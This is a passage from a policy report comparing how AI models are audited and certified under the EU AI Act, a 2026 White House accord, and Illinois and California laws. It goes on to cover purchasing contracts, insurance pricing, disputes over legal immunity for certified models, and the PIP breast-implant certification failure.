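If an outside evaluator wrongly clears a model, the Commission can still investigate, order the provider to withdraw the model, or impose a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission considers commitments under the code when setting the fine. The Act does not give providers immunity from claims by injured people.

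### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to four layers of control: internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no regulatory requirements.

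The accord also lets the companies choose their own auditors and does not specify a testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article about a "giant loophole" in the accord, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells this kind of assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may provide it, but the question is fair.

On 3 December the White House announced dates for some of the steps, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditor is due a month before the standards it would presumably apply. The board committees "will aim" to hold a first compliance review by the end of January.

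A company that misses these dates breaks a promise but not the law, although a false public claim about an audit might breach consumer-protection rules. The accord could later matter in Illinois, where a developer can comply with the state's Act by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated, if the audits it requires are at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A voluntary accord is very unlikely to meet that test, but a federal rule based on it might.

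| | Who assesses | Against what | With what access | Legal protection for passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A third party with no financial interest in the developer | The Act's requirements and the developer's own framework | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | None |
| California SB 813 | A state-designated organisation, if the developer hires one | Methods the organisation proposes and standards the state identifies | Whatever the developer agrees to | The audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit |
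| California AB 1405 | A registered auditor, from 2029 | The state law that the audit concerns | Whatever the developer agrees to, with gaps reported | None |
| EU AI Act | The Commission or its experts; outside evaluators under the code | The Act's duties and the code | For the Commission, the model's interface and source code | The code helps to show compliance; a harmonised standard would create a presumption |
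| White House accord | An auditor or evaluator of the company's choice | The company's own controls | Whatever the company agrees to | None |

The example certificate would satisfy none of these on its own, because it contains no finding about a safety framework or any other legal duty.

### What a buyer can put in a contract

Buyers can ask for more than these laws require, because a contract can specify the exact product and the evidence for it. In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC asks that banks and other financial institutions document their conclusion about each high-risk AI deployment. The conclusion would identify the system, its limits, the test findings and the person accountable for the decision.

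The team that wants to deploy the system would make the case for it, a separate function would challenge that case, and internal auditors would check that the controls work. Outside assessors would help where the bank lacks the skills, independence or access to judge for itself, but the bank would make the final decision. AIUC does not ask the Board to prescribe a certificate, and its submission is a consultation response that is not binding.

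AIUC also suggests measuring how much an agent could do before someone stops it. Suppose the bank's assistant can issue 30 refunds a minute of up to $200 each, and staff need 20 minutes to notice a fault and shut it down. It could wrongly pay out at most $200 × 30 × 20 = $120,000. With a limit of $5,000 per refund, the maximum would be $3 million.

The wording of a purchasing condition determines who pays for a mistake. If the contract says only that the supplier must hold a certain certificate, a supplier with a wrongly issued certificate has met the condition, and the buyer may have no claim. The buyer is better protected if the supplier also warrants that the information behind the certificate is true and that the service will stay within stated limits. The contract should also require the supplier to give notice if the model changes or the certificate is suspended, and allow the buyer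 to leave in either case.

A promise in an announcement or on a "trust" page is marketing unless the contract repeats it. Even a warranty is worth little if another clause makes a service credit the only remedy, as Microsoft's and Google's terms do for downtime. Suing the certifier may also be difficult because the bank is usually not its client, though the outcome would depend on the report's terms and local law.

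### What a certificate does to the price of insurance

An insurer may charge less for a certified agent if it expects fewer claims. If certified agents have a 1 percent yearly chance of a $10 million claim and uncertified ones have a 3 percent chance, the expected losses are $100,000 and $300,000 a year, so the insurer could offer a large discount.

Now suppose a tenth of the certificates are wrong, and the agents that hold them are as risky as uncertified ones. The average expected loss for certified agents is then $120,000, so an insurer that prices for $100,000 loses, on average, $20,000 a year per policy. If it later raises its prices, companies with sound certificates help cover the losses from agents with unsound ones.

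Claims would expose the error very slowly. An insurer with 100 such policies would expect 1.2 claims a year instead of one, a difference nobody could distinguish from chance. The insurer would need about 16,000 policy-years of data to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the higher rate, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. Insurers therefore cannot rely on claims alone to judge whether a certifier is too lenient.

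Agents that share a model can also fail together. If all 100 agents ran on the example provider's model and one faulty update led to a full claim on every policy, the insurer would owe $1 billion, compared with expected losses of $10 million a year. The insurer would not see this risk from the agents' separate certificates unless it compared the models behind them. AIUC recommends that institutions and authorities track how many organisations depend on the same model or platform.

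An AIUC certificate can qualify an agent for insurance, but it doesn't mean the agent is insured. Only the policy determines who is covered, for which harms, in which countries and up to what amount. A buyer should check whether cover ends if the certificate lapses or the vendor changes the model without telling the insurer. The insurer will normally have to pay a valid claim even if the certifier made an honest mistake, but it may be able to refuse if the vendor lied to obtain the certificate. In that case, the injured party depends on whether the vendor can pay.

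### The dispute over legal protection

The March 2025 version of SB 813 would have given civil immunity for harms caused by a certified AI model or application, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Private bodies designated by the attorney general would have certified the models and applications. A later version, described in an analysis for the California State Assembly, would have created a state commission with one set of standards for minimum legal compliance and another for advanced safety. The enacted law includes neither the immunity nor the commission.

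Supporters of legal protection expect it to lead companies to accept outside scrutiny they would otherwise avoid. Opponents expect companies to seek out weak certifiers and expect injured people to lose their right to compensation.

The incentive that supporters describe is real, and an invented example shows its size. Suppose a provider expects to pay $2 million a year in claims and an audit costs $300,000. Full immunity would save it $1.7 million a year after the cost of the audit. If the audit counts only as evidence and reduces expected payments by a tenth, it saves $200,000, which is less than it costs. On these figures, few providers would seek an SB 813 audit for its legal effect alone, though some might want one to attract customers.

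The same figures support the opponents. With $2 million at stake, a provider would pay well for a certifier that was sure to pass it, and the provider's victims would bear the losses. The ban on fees that depend on the result would not remove this pressure while providers can choose their certifier. The enacted California law leaves the decision to the court, so victims do not lose their remedies. Illinois makes the audit compulsory, which subjects companies to scrutiny without offering them protection.

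The case of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) shows what can happen to injured people when a certificate is wrong, even without immunity. PIP sold breast implants across Europe based on an approval from TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier it paid to assess its quality system. PIP secretly filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010 and PIP collapsed, so patients sought compensation from the certifier and PIP's insurer.

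TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, with advance notice each time. It did not examine PIP's business records or have the implants tested. In 2017, in a case brought by a German patient, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that certifiers had no general duty to examine records, test devices or make surprise visits, though they had to act on signs of a problem. The court left certifiers' liability to patients to national law. The German patient lost her case, but a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. PIP's insurance covered only harm that occurred in France, and the Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that the EU's ban on discrimination by nationality did not prevent this limit.

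The case supports the opponents' fear of weak certifiers, since the approval stood for years while the fraud went on. It less directly supports their fear about remedies. PIP had no immunity, and patients struggled to get compensation because the company was insolvent, its insurance was narrow and the certifier's liability varied by country. A single fraud also cannot show how many unsafe implants the same system kept off the market.

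The EU responded with a 2017 regulation on medical devices that requires certifiers to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years. The Illinois Act, SB 813 and AB 1405 contain no such requirement for AI developers.
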